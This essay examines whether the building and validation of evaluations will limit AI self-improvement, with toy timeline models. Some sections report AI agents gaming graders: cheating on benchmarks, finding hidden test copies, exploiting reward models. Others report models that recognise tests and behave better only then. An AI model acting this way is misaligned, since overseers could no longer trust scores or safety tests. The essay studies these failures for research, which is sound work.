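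An average of two experts is itself noisy, so these figures understate the judges' accuracy. If the errors of the experts and the AI are all independent, an AI judge's correlation with the verdict of a very large panel is 0.60–0.70 after a standard correction, and a single expert's is 0.75. Suppose an expert can read 100 proposals and an AI judge at 0.65 can read 10,000. By the selection formula, the expert's choice has an expected gain of 1.88 and the AI's choice 2.50. The AI judge is slightly less accurate but makes the better choice because it reads more proposals, as long as its errors are normally distributed and a large panel of experts would be right about what is valuable.

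That second condition is doubtful for research. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared the two AI-written research reports in each of ten pairs. Two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The AI judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time (confidence interval 54% to 80%). So the AI did at least as well as a typical expert, but that is a low standard on a task where experts agreed only slightly more often than chance.

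Agreement looks much better when people divide the judgement into small questions. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators checked an AI judge's scores on 254 criteria and found 97.5% of them reasonable. But somebody had to choose the criteria. The annotators also saw the AI's score and reasons before giving their opinion, and it is easier to accept a plausible score than to reach the same one independently.

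Some AI judges are systematically too generous. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and gave much higher marks for legal substance than the human committee did, even though it had been given the correct analysis. GPT-4o is now an old model, but *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports a more recent test of twelve frontier models on 1,099 research proposals taken from conference submissions, in which the models were too optimistic about whether the proposals were sound. Such optimism would affect which proposal wins if it mainly benefited well-written bad proposals, rather than raising every score equally.

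Reward models, which labs train to score answers during reinforcement learning, have larger errors of this kind. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit the grader. The models scored the good answer higher in 68–84% of pairs on average. When the exploit was to remove expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones, so using bigger graders won't necessarily fix this.

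### A ranking of signals and four ways to fail

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, which covers 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that AI systems can improve against by how far a lab can trust them:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, never accept a wrong answer.
2. Running code against tests is reliable but incomplete, since a wrong program can pass.
3. Learned judges, including reward models and language models, are only as good as their own judgement.
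4. A model's assessment of itself, for example its confidence in an answer, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

Self-improvement has worked best with signals near the top of this list. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Faster and cheaper experiments may partly explain it.

In one experiment, researchers had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work ten times without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the rounds. A single outside check in the third round was enough to restore progress, which suggests that even a little outside checking can help a lot.

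The survey also describes four ways in which a self-improvement loop can fail. In a *self-confirming loop*, the model and its grader share the same mistakes, so training rewards the errors the model makes with the most confidence. In *collapse*, a model trained on its own outputs loses rare kinds of content and degenerates. In *diversity collapse*, a system that writes its own problems narrows to the few kinds that earn high reward. In *frame lock-in*, everything works as intended, but the objective is no longer worth pursuing.

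A lab can detect the first three from data the loop already produces, such as the model's confidence or the variety of its tasks. Frame lock-in doesn't show up in this data, because the scores are accurate and still rising. Better graders don't help with it. Somebody has to look at the goal from outside and notice that it has become outdated, which is a different skill from judging whether a proposal is sound.

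An AI system has caught a misleading score at least once. The survey describes an automated system that ran the whole post-training process of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks without human help. The system detected that its development score was reaching record highs while an external score stayed flat, which it could do because people had supplied the external score. It then began to count a high development score against a candidate. It finished eighth of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard.

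### What to check a new evaluation against

Suppose an AI system writes a new evaluation of research proposals. To find c, the lab has to compare the scores with something. It could use an older evaluation, but somebody must have validated that one, and agreement between the two may only mean that they share the same faults. Scannell and Bosley show that adding a second filter can even make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first filter and poorly with the real outcome. Eventually, the lab has to compare the scores with something other than another grader's scores. The table lists three candidates.

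| Anchor | What it confirms | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Scores match expert opinion | Hours or days per item, plus the time to find experts |
| Transfer to held-out tasks | Training on the evaluation improves something else | One training run, from about two hours for a small model to three months or more for the largest |
| Real-world outcomes | High-scoring work turned out to be useful | Months or years |

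AI can reduce the amount of human judgement needed without replacing it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having an AI rate everything and experts rate a sample, with the experts' ratings treated as correct. When AI ratings are plentiful and have a correlation ρ with the experts', the standard result is that the number of expert ratings needed falls by a fraction ρ². A correlation of 0.9 cuts the number needed from 100 to 19, while a correlation of 0.55, roughly the level in *IdeaScientist*, cuts it only to 70. Agreement also varies a lot within one field. The same paper cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and AI ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

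Most developers of AI-written training tasks rely on transfer, which means checking whether training on those tasks improves performance on held-out ones. This is a more objective test, but the held-out tasks are evaluations too, and people usually wrote them. They also become less reliable with reuse. If a lab tries fifty ways of generating tasks and keeps whichever does best on the held-out set, the winner's score will overstate its quality because the lab selected for that score.

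Real-world outcomes come closest to what the lab cares about, but they arrive last, often after the lab has moved on to another generation of models. They also have many causes, so a good idea can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Small improvements in an evaluation are hard to confirm against any of these. To have an 80% chance of showing that c is 0.6 rather than 0.5, at the usual 5% significance level, a lab needs about 380 ideas whose true value it already knows. Testing that many is feasible when each idea takes a two-hour run on a small model, but not when each takes a full-size training run. A lab could therefore raise or lower c by 0.1 in the research that matters most to it without detecting the change. Detecting a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would take only about 47 ideas.

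These delays don't apply to every evaluation separately, because a lab that has validated a procedure for making evaluations can then trust thousands of evaluations made with it. The lab can also start using them before validation finishes if it is willing to undo mistakes later. But Luo and colleagues argue that weaknesses which were harmless when people built a benchmark become exploitable as agents improve. Among the tasks that both Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 had passed, only the newer model cheated on 25, and only the older one cheated on one. A validation done with last year's model may therefore be weak evidence that the procedure works for this year's.

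### Solved problems and understanding in mathematics

A score in mathematics can diverge from the goal even when proof checkers do the grading. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners objected to AI companies' push to solve mathematical problems as a benchmark. In their statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao published on his blog, they accept that AI can now solve major open problems. But they argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing answers faster and faster could harm that understanding.

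The medallists say that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because a person could rarely solve one without it. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. In the selection formula, c was high while people did the solving and fell when a new kind of solver arrived, although the problems and the standard of proof stayed the same. If a lab validates an evaluation on work by people or an older model, c may likewise fall when the lab uses that evaluation on a new model.

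The statement also suggests how slow the real-world anchor can be. Some mathematical ideas take decades or centuries to become tools that everybody uses, which is too long to wait to find out whether a theorem was worth proving.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disputes the complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the idea of understanding has changed before, as with computer-assisted proofs and proofs too long for any one person to absorb. A community of mathematicians may have to interpret what AI produces, which Nguyen doesn't consider a defect. The two sides disagree about what mathematics is for, and a proof checker can't settle that disagreement. If Nguyen is right, part of the gap between score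 and goal will close because the goal will change.

### AI as the auditor

Human-made evaluations also have many faults. OpenAI examined coding benchmarks and found problem descriptions that didn't match their tests, and tests so strict that they rejected correct solutions. Programmers had written those tests to confirm one particular change, and benchmark builders later reused them as a general standard. The loophole in SWE-Bench Pro was also a human oversight. The fair comparison for an AI-written grader is therefore a human-made one, and those already fail quite often. OpenAI also says that better models have made such flaws easier to find.

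There is good evidence that AI can find and repair errors in graders. Luo and colleagues describe a system in which one agent attacks a grader, another repairs it, and a third confirms that honest solutions still pass. They found that agents could cheat on 16% of 1,968 tasks knowing only the task description. On KernelBench, a benchmark of low-level code for AI chips, the repairs cut the success rate of attacks from 62% to zero. Another automated audit got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the tasks. This kind of checking is already part of production at Xiaomi, where the MiMo team has an agent probe its training environments for leaks before using them.

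Repairs can fail in ways that repeating the original exploit doesn't reveal. In one of the three cases Luo and colleagues followed closely, a patch stopped agents from reading a hidden test through the version history, and the original exploit no longer worked. But a second copy of the test was still on the machine, and one of seven new attempts found it. The team removed the copy, ran fresh attempts and found no further access. In another case, blocking the internet made a task so hard that only one of nine fresh attempts passed. Every repair therefore needs new runs by capable agents, which take computing time but not much human time.

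The auditor itself still needs to be checked. Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 39 runs and agreed on whether the pass was legitimate in 34 of them. Because nearly all the runs fell into one category, they would have agreed on about 32 by chance. The AI judges matched the two people on all 31 runs to which both people had given the same detailed label. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and an auditor is most useful in the cases where people disagree.

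AI is also unusually well suited to finding loopholes, because it can easily tell when it has found one. It has succeeded when the grader gives full marks to a solution that plainly didn't do the work. An auditor has no comparable signal that an otherwise sound task measures the wrong thing. AI auditing should therefore remove many of the heavy-tailed errors, which do the most damage when a lab has many ideas to choose from. It will do less to narrow the ordinary gap between score and value.

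### Research that is easy to score

The uneven supply of good graders could also favour some kinds of AI research over others. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, expects automation to accelerate capability research, which makes AI systems more able, much more than alignment research, which tries to make them do what people intend. Capability research has benchmarks with known answers, while alignment researchers want properties such as honesty and a willingness to accept correction, which are hard to define and harder to score.

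The divide is not that clean. Agents have already made progress on alignment problems when people gave them a score, as in Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors and the later work on ten kinds of failure. Lermen also says that models can't fake high performance on capability benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with a 73% violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro. Still, a lab can close the loophole and rerun the test to learn what the model can do.

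Alignment tests have another source of error, because a model may behave well only when it recognises it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model mentioned being in a test in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected such awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, misaligned behaviour increased modestly. A lab can't fully validate such a test by adding more of the same kind, since the model may recognise those too.

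Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens a day, roughly ten thousand times what 1,000 full-time researchers could read. Automated graders would therefore have to do nearly all the checking, and labs find graders for alignment research the hardest to build and validate.

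## Scenarios in which evaluation supply does or does not limit progress

If a lab can't build and validate new graders as fast as it does the rest of its research, evaluation work will take up more and more of each round. How much this slows progress depends on how evaluation time changes from one round to the next. The toy model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how some possibilities compare.

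Suppose a lab improves its AI in steps of equal size. In each step it makes new evaluations and then does the research, which includes training the new model. Research takes 8 months in the first step, and the time halves with each later step because each new AI does research faster than the last. Evaluation work takes 2 months in the first step. The table shows five steps under four assumptions about what happens to evaluation work after the first step.

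| Case | Evaluation time after the first step | Months for each of five steps | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | Stays at 2 months | 10, 6, 4, 3, 2.5 | 25.5 |
| Full automation | Halves each step | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.6 | 19.4 |
| Constant handicap | Halves each step, but every step takes 50% longer | 15, 7.5, 3.75, 1.9, 0.9 | 29.1 |
| Harder tests | Grows 25% each step | 10, 6.5, 5.1, 4.9, 5.4 | 31.9 |

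With a fixed evaluation time, steps shrink toward a minimum of 2 months. However fast research becomes, the lab can't improve its AI more than five times as fast as it did at the start. Ord uses "generation time" for the time one trip around the loop takes. If generation time has a minimum, progress eventually becomes linear when each round adds a fixed amount of capability, and exponential when each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible. Progress would accelerate while rounds were getting shorter, then continue at a high but constant growth rate until AI came close to some ceiling.

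With full automation, the lab could fit any number of steps into 20 months. Ord describes an early model of this kind, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Once AI does the work of making computers faster, each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next one. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so infinitely many would fit into four years. In practice, steps can't keep getting shorter, because a three-month training run doesn't fit into a step of 0.6 months. Something other than evaluation would then limit progress.

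The constant-handicap case takes longer than the fixed-time case over these five steps, although it ends up far faster. It gets ahead only at the seventh step. A lab's total progress in its first two years of automated research is therefore a poor guide to whether evaluations will hold it back later.

If tests keep getting harder to make, progress speeds up until the fourth step and then slows down. The ninth step would take about 12 months, longer than the first.

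The toy model's assumption that research time halves at every step is generous. With Forethought's median r of 1.2 and the other values used earlier, software efficiency has to double about 20 times before a doubling takes half as long as it did at the start. So either each step in the toy model is an enormous advance, or the model assumes much more acceleration than Forethought expects.

### If the two kinds of work overlap

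A lab can write evaluations for the next model while still doing the research. If the two kinds of work overlap completely, each step takes as long as the slower one. The steps then take 8, 4, 2, 2 and 2 months in the fixed-time case, and 8, 4, 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 months in the harder-tests case.

Overlapping research and evaluation makes every case faster, but it also hides the coming evaluation limit. With a fixed evaluation time, the first three steps look exactly like full automation, and then acceleration stops abruptly. The lab would have had little reason to hire evaluation designers before then, because research had always taken longer than evaluation.

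Complete overlap is unlikely because labs learn what to test next partly from a new model's failures. If half of the evaluation work has to wait until the research is finished, the fixed-time case takes 9, 5, 3, 2 and 2 months. Extra teams could prepare the other half several steps ahead, which would lower the minimum from two months to one.

Reusing evaluations has a similar effect. If a set of evaluations stays useful for two steps instead of one, the average evaluation time per step halves. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how long benchmarks last. Models went from low single-digit scores to near the maximum in two years on SWE-bench, which tests bug fixing in real software. They went from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce published research results. In the fixed-time case, fifteen months would cover the first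 step and most of the second, and two years would cover the first four steps. These lifetimes would probably shrink as AI improved faster.

### Forethought's argument for a constant handicap

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) examines whether companies would run short of good training data once AI does the research. The essay covers data in general, but much of that data is evaluation work, and its examples of better data include more difficult RL environments.

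Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, meaning the same capability from less compute and less data, so they don't require ever more data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

The forecasts do rely on better data, though. So far, labs have mostly gotten it from people and things people made. They filter the internet, pay experts to demonstrate their work, and build RL environments where a model has to recreate existing software. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models. Forethought uses the term *human-quality ceiling* for the best data labs can easily get this way.

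Once AI has learned what it can from existing human knowledge, it has to make better data than any that exists. It could think about a problem for much longer than usual and train on the result, or design environments that reward better software than people have ever written. Forethought expects this to work, because it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve the problem. But it will be slower than extracting what people already know.

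The argument depends on the claim that this loss slows every later stage by about the same proportion. Suppose an intelligence explosion would have taken 4 months to get from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI, and 1 month from there to superintelligence. With the handicap, the stages might take 6 months and 1.5 months. Both stages take 50% longer, but the second is still four times as fast as the first.

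Forethought adds a second handicap, which it calls the paradigm tax. When AI first matches human researchers overall, it will probably still need far more examples than a person does to learn something new. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the Transformer, the design nearly all of them use, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs, but no such material would exist for a technique that AI had just invented. Human-made RL environments for AI research would also lose value as AI reorganised the research.

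A lab could compensate for this handicap by having AI generate many varied examples of each new technique, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. The handicap disappears once AI can learn new concepts from little data. Forethought expects both handicaps to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long. In the toy model, doubling the length of every step would extend five fully automated steps from 19.4 months to 38.8.

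The effect could also reverse. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, this difficulty has already been slowing recent progress, and forecasters' extrapolations include the slowdown. Passing the ceiling would end the slowdown, so progress would accelerate more than they expect. Forethought leans towards a sudden handicap instead, because extracting existing knowledge is a different activity from constructing new data. It also notes that data in many fields is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which Forethought considers plausible but doesn't measure, the handicap is small.

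### Whether the handicap is equal at every stage

An equal handicap could mean an equal percentage or an equal number of months. Adding 50% to stages of 4 months and 1 month makes them 6 months and 1.5 months long, while adding 2 months to each makes them 6 months and 3 months long. The first stage is the same length either way, but if the pattern continues in later stages, a fixed percentage leads to the constant-handicap case and a fixed number of months leads to the fixed-time case.

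The percentage is right when AI does the extra work. An AI that does research twice as fast can also write training tasks twice as fast, so the added time shrinks at the same rate as the research time. This probably covers most of what Forethought means by constructing better data.

A fixed number of months is more accurate when the extra work has to wait for people or events. Human baselines, expert panels, validation against full-size training runs and learning from customers all cause such delays. If users take six months to notice a kind of mistake, a lab that relies on them will learn of it after six months, however fast its agents work. Forethought's reasoning is therefore stronger for making training tasks than for checking whether a new measure of research still reflects what the lab wants.

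Even a handicap measured as a percentage might not stay constant. Forethought's example assumes such strong acceleration that the second stage would still be shorter than the first if the handicap made it five times as long. But with an r of 1.2 and the same values as before, each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the last, so a handicap that grew by 3.5% with each doubling would be enough to stop the acceleration. With an r of 3.6, the top of Forethought's range, the handicap could grow by up to 16% with each doubling without stopping it.

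A handicap that grows for a while and then stops slows progress much less than one that keeps growing. If human material gradually lost its relevance, so that the handicap rose from 20% to 100% over five steps, fully automated steps would take 12, 7, 4, 2.25 and 1.25 months. If the underlying acceleration were weak, the same rise would slow progress at first, but progress would accelerate again once the handicap stopped growing.

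Losing human data is a limited handicap, because the most a lab can lose is all of it. But there is no obvious limit to how hard it could become to write tests that challenge the newest model and to close the loopholes it can find. The difficulty may not grow in practice, because the AI that writes the tests also improves. Forethought's argument doesn't establish that, however, which is the best reason to doubt that its conclusion about data also applies to evaluations.

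Forethought is less confident about what happens before the explosion, and says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Coding data is abundant, but much less data demonstrates good research taste. If skills learned through RL continue to carry over poorly to new tasks, labs may have to build environments for most parts of the research process. In the toy model, this would add time before the first step.

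Shortages could also return afterwards, when AI has to learn ordinary jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. Recording would impose a fixed four-month delay, but labs would face it once for each occupation, not at every step of AI research.

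### Whether a few general measures are enough

A lab might not need AI to write excellent evaluations if a few existing measures could guide most of its research. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, defends roughly this view against Cindy Wu, who objected on X that improving on a metric involves defining it. Wu thinks that most of the work of making general AI is turning fuzzy concepts into measures AI can't game, and that Patel skips this work by saying AI will automate data.

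Patel answers that some measures would work for any kind of AI. A lab can check how well a model predicts text held out of training, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. It could also train a model only on texts from before 1700 and see how quickly the model works out general relativity.

Measuring how well a model predicts held-out text can't show whether an agent will finish a long job. Rediscovering general relativity is a single test, so a lab that tried hundreds of training methods on it would end up with one that suits that discovery. Unfamiliar video games look more promising because AI could produce many of them, but someone would have to check that each new game requires a new skill.

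Patel is more persuasive about how widely learning methods apply. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming. A lab that wants a better way of learning therefore needs enough evaluations to compare learning methods, not an evaluation for every skill. Forethought makes the same point and suggests developing a method on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different ones. For example, a lab could develop a method on coding and mathematics and test it on World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software.

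Patel also argues that improving data takes mostly machine learning skill. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared pre-training datasets and model architectures from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress than better architectures did. The public datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text, which don't require a researcher to be an expert in law or medicine. An AI that is good at machine learning research could presumably make these improvements too. But the study covers only pre-training, where the text itself provides the score, so it provides little evidence about tasks that need a new grader.

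Full automation also requires AI systems to write varied evaluations. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that a swarm of agents usually consists of copies of one model, and warns that such a system converges on similar tasks. A thousand agents might then produce a range of evaluations little wider than one agent would. Labs can reduce this problem by using several models and by starting from varied human material, but human material will help less as AI moves beyond what people have written about.

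### Reasons to expect less acceleration

Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, that AI helps to improve AI but that friction will prevent runaway self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement needs a closed loop in which each model brings bigger gains than the last and nothing is lost along the way. Lambert expects losses to grow as labs add more agents and compute, partly because the agents repeat each other's work. He thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

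A linear trend would fit the fixed-time case if each step added the same amount of capability. Lambert's other main idea, the "complexity brake", is closer to the harder-tests case. He borrows it from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that further progress becomes harder as scientists learn more about intelligence.

Lambert's most relevant objection is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's prediction loss, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

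A lab needs graders for all the abilities it cares about, even those it never trains on, because a change that improves one ability can harm the others. Suppose a lab cares about 50 abilities besides its main score, and a change that improves the main score has a 5% chance of harming each of them. If these risks are independent, only about 8% of such changes harm nothing, and a lab with a single grader can't tell which ones they are.

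Later work has weakened the objection that agents can't handle several measures. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents improved several safety benchmarks at once while preserving general ability. But people had chosen those benchmarks, so the objection still applies to choosing which abilities to measure.

Naam (2026) doubts that research would speed up enough for evaluations to matter. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* puts the self-improvement loop at roughly five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In Burtsev's terms, that suggests a reproduction number between 0.1 and 0.2, so an initial improvement would lead to further gains totaling 11–25% of its size before the process died out. Better evaluation alone could close that gap only if labs now lose 80–90% of their potential gains between finding an improvement and building it into the next model.

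If Naam is right, the toy model's research time would not halve, and steps might even get longer unless the lab kept adding resources. In a September essay, Naam found no sign of runaway acceleration. The rough doubling that METR found at Anthropic in November is evidence of some acceleration, and Lorica adds that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But the doubling doesn't refute Naam's main claim, since a loop too weak to sustain itself can still produce a one-time doubling.

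According to Forethought, a shortage of compute could prevent acceleration even if data and evaluations were plentiful, because some new algorithms only help when labs train larger models. If software improved half as fast with training compute held constant, the estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and progress would slow down over time instead of accelerating.

A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion is difficult or impossible until AI learns from examples about as efficiently as people do. The difficulty is specific to judgement. Research taste has to keep up as research advances, and each new kind of research offers only a few results to learn from at first. A human researcher may learn something useful from ten large experiments, while an AI that needs thousands of examples has to wait for more results or keep relying on what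 it learned from earlier research.

Forethought's essay offers a partial answer, which is that people could keep doing the parts of research that have little data, and an AI working alone could compensate with constant checking and a great deal of thinking. That seems reasonable for avoiding disasters but less convincing for evaluation design, because checking requires a standard, which is what the AI would be struggling to learn. The lab could make synthetic examples of a new technique, but it couldn't generate the results of large experiments that nobody had run. If the commenter is right, a lab would stay near the fixed-time case until AI learned more efficiently, and might then move quickly to full automation.

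### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic's essay on AI that builds itself describes three futures. In the one Anthropic thinks it is probably heading into, AI does much of the development while people still set research directions and judge results. Anthropic suggests that a company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Those figures imply that each person gets 100 to 1,000 times as much done. Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic describes setting directions as a single-digit percentage of the work. If people kept doing 1% to 9% of the work at their present pace, Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of 11 to 100. Larger gains would require people to direct and judge much faster, or to put their judgement into evaluations that AI could reuse.

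This future resembles the fixed-time case, though evaluation time may fall slowly as people get better tools. Anthropic already reports a backlog consistent with it, in which employees working with capable models produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Choosing among ideas is one of the main uses of an evaluation, so part of the backlog may come from a lack of good evaluations. It may also come from a lack of compute or staff.

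In another future, the trend stalls, possibly because the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one requires a new architecture, not just more compute and data. Shortages of chips or energy could have the same effect. If the missing judgement were the kind needed to write harder evaluations, the stall would look like the harder-tests case.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. That evidence is weakest for abilities that are hard to measure, which are the ones a lab would need for work where evaluations are scarce.

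In the remaining scenario, AI research is fully automated. AI designs its own successors, and the pace depends on compute, which sets the minimum length of each round, and on how fast AI finds more efficient methods. People would mostly move to oversight and verification. If a company required them to finish that work before the next round could begin, evaluation would again add a fixed amount of time to each round. Governments could also impose such a delay. Ord lists meaningful human control and limits on monthly capability gains among the possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement.

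### How to tell the cases apart

The best sign of which scenario applies is the length of each step relative to the one before, together with the share of the step spent on evaluation. The table gives both for the toy model when the two kinds of work are done one after the other. In the constant-handicap case, the slowdown begins after the first step.

| Case | Length of each step relative to the last | Evaluation's share of each step | What the lab would notice |
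|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 60%, 67%, 75%, 83% | Rises from 20% to 80% | Ideas and models wait for tests, and adding agents doesn't shorten the wait |
| Full automation | 50% every time | Stays at 20% | Making and validating an evaluation speeds up as much as other research |
| Constant handicap | 75% once, then 50% | Flat, perhaps after one jump | One slowdown as human material loses its value, then renewed acceleration |
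| Harder tests | 65%, 79%, 96%, 110% | Rises from 20% to 91% | Each new set of evaluations takes longer than the last |

A single slow step doesn't show whether acceleration will resume. When the constant handicap begins, the new step takes 75% as long as the previous one, but this could also happen with a fixed evaluation time, so the lab has to see at least one more step. Overlapping work makes the length of each step less informative, so the lab would also have to record how long evaluations take even before they cause delays.

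The current evidence fits every case. From a 10-month step to the next, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast if evaluation time is fixed, twice as fast with full automation, and 1.5 times as fast if tests get harder. With a constant handicap that hasn't begun yet, progress also doubles in speed. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic is roughly 2 times, with a confidence interval that Mowshowitz gives as about 1.3 to 3 times.

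METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck over the next year doesn't settle the question either. According to Lorica, METR interviewed roughly 15 employees and reviewed internal data and surveys. In the fixed-time case, evaluation still takes only a third of the second step, so most employees would reasonably name research or compute as the main constraint. Evaluation wouldn't take up most of a step until the fourth. The finding is better evidence against the harder-tests case, in which evaluation already takes 61% of the third step.

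Ord suggests requiring frontier labs to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning with automatic graders. These reports would be much more useful if they also included how long the labs took to make and validate the evaluations for each round. Benchmark scores can't replace these figures, because they measure how much a model improved but not which step the lab was waiting on.

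Ord also warns that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. A lab that measured two fully automated steps could still run short of evaluations at the third. Some kinds of self-improvement have no clear generations, since a company can change the software around a model many times between training runs. In those cases, the company could report how long it usually takes after proposing a change to get a test result it trusts enough to adopt or reject it.
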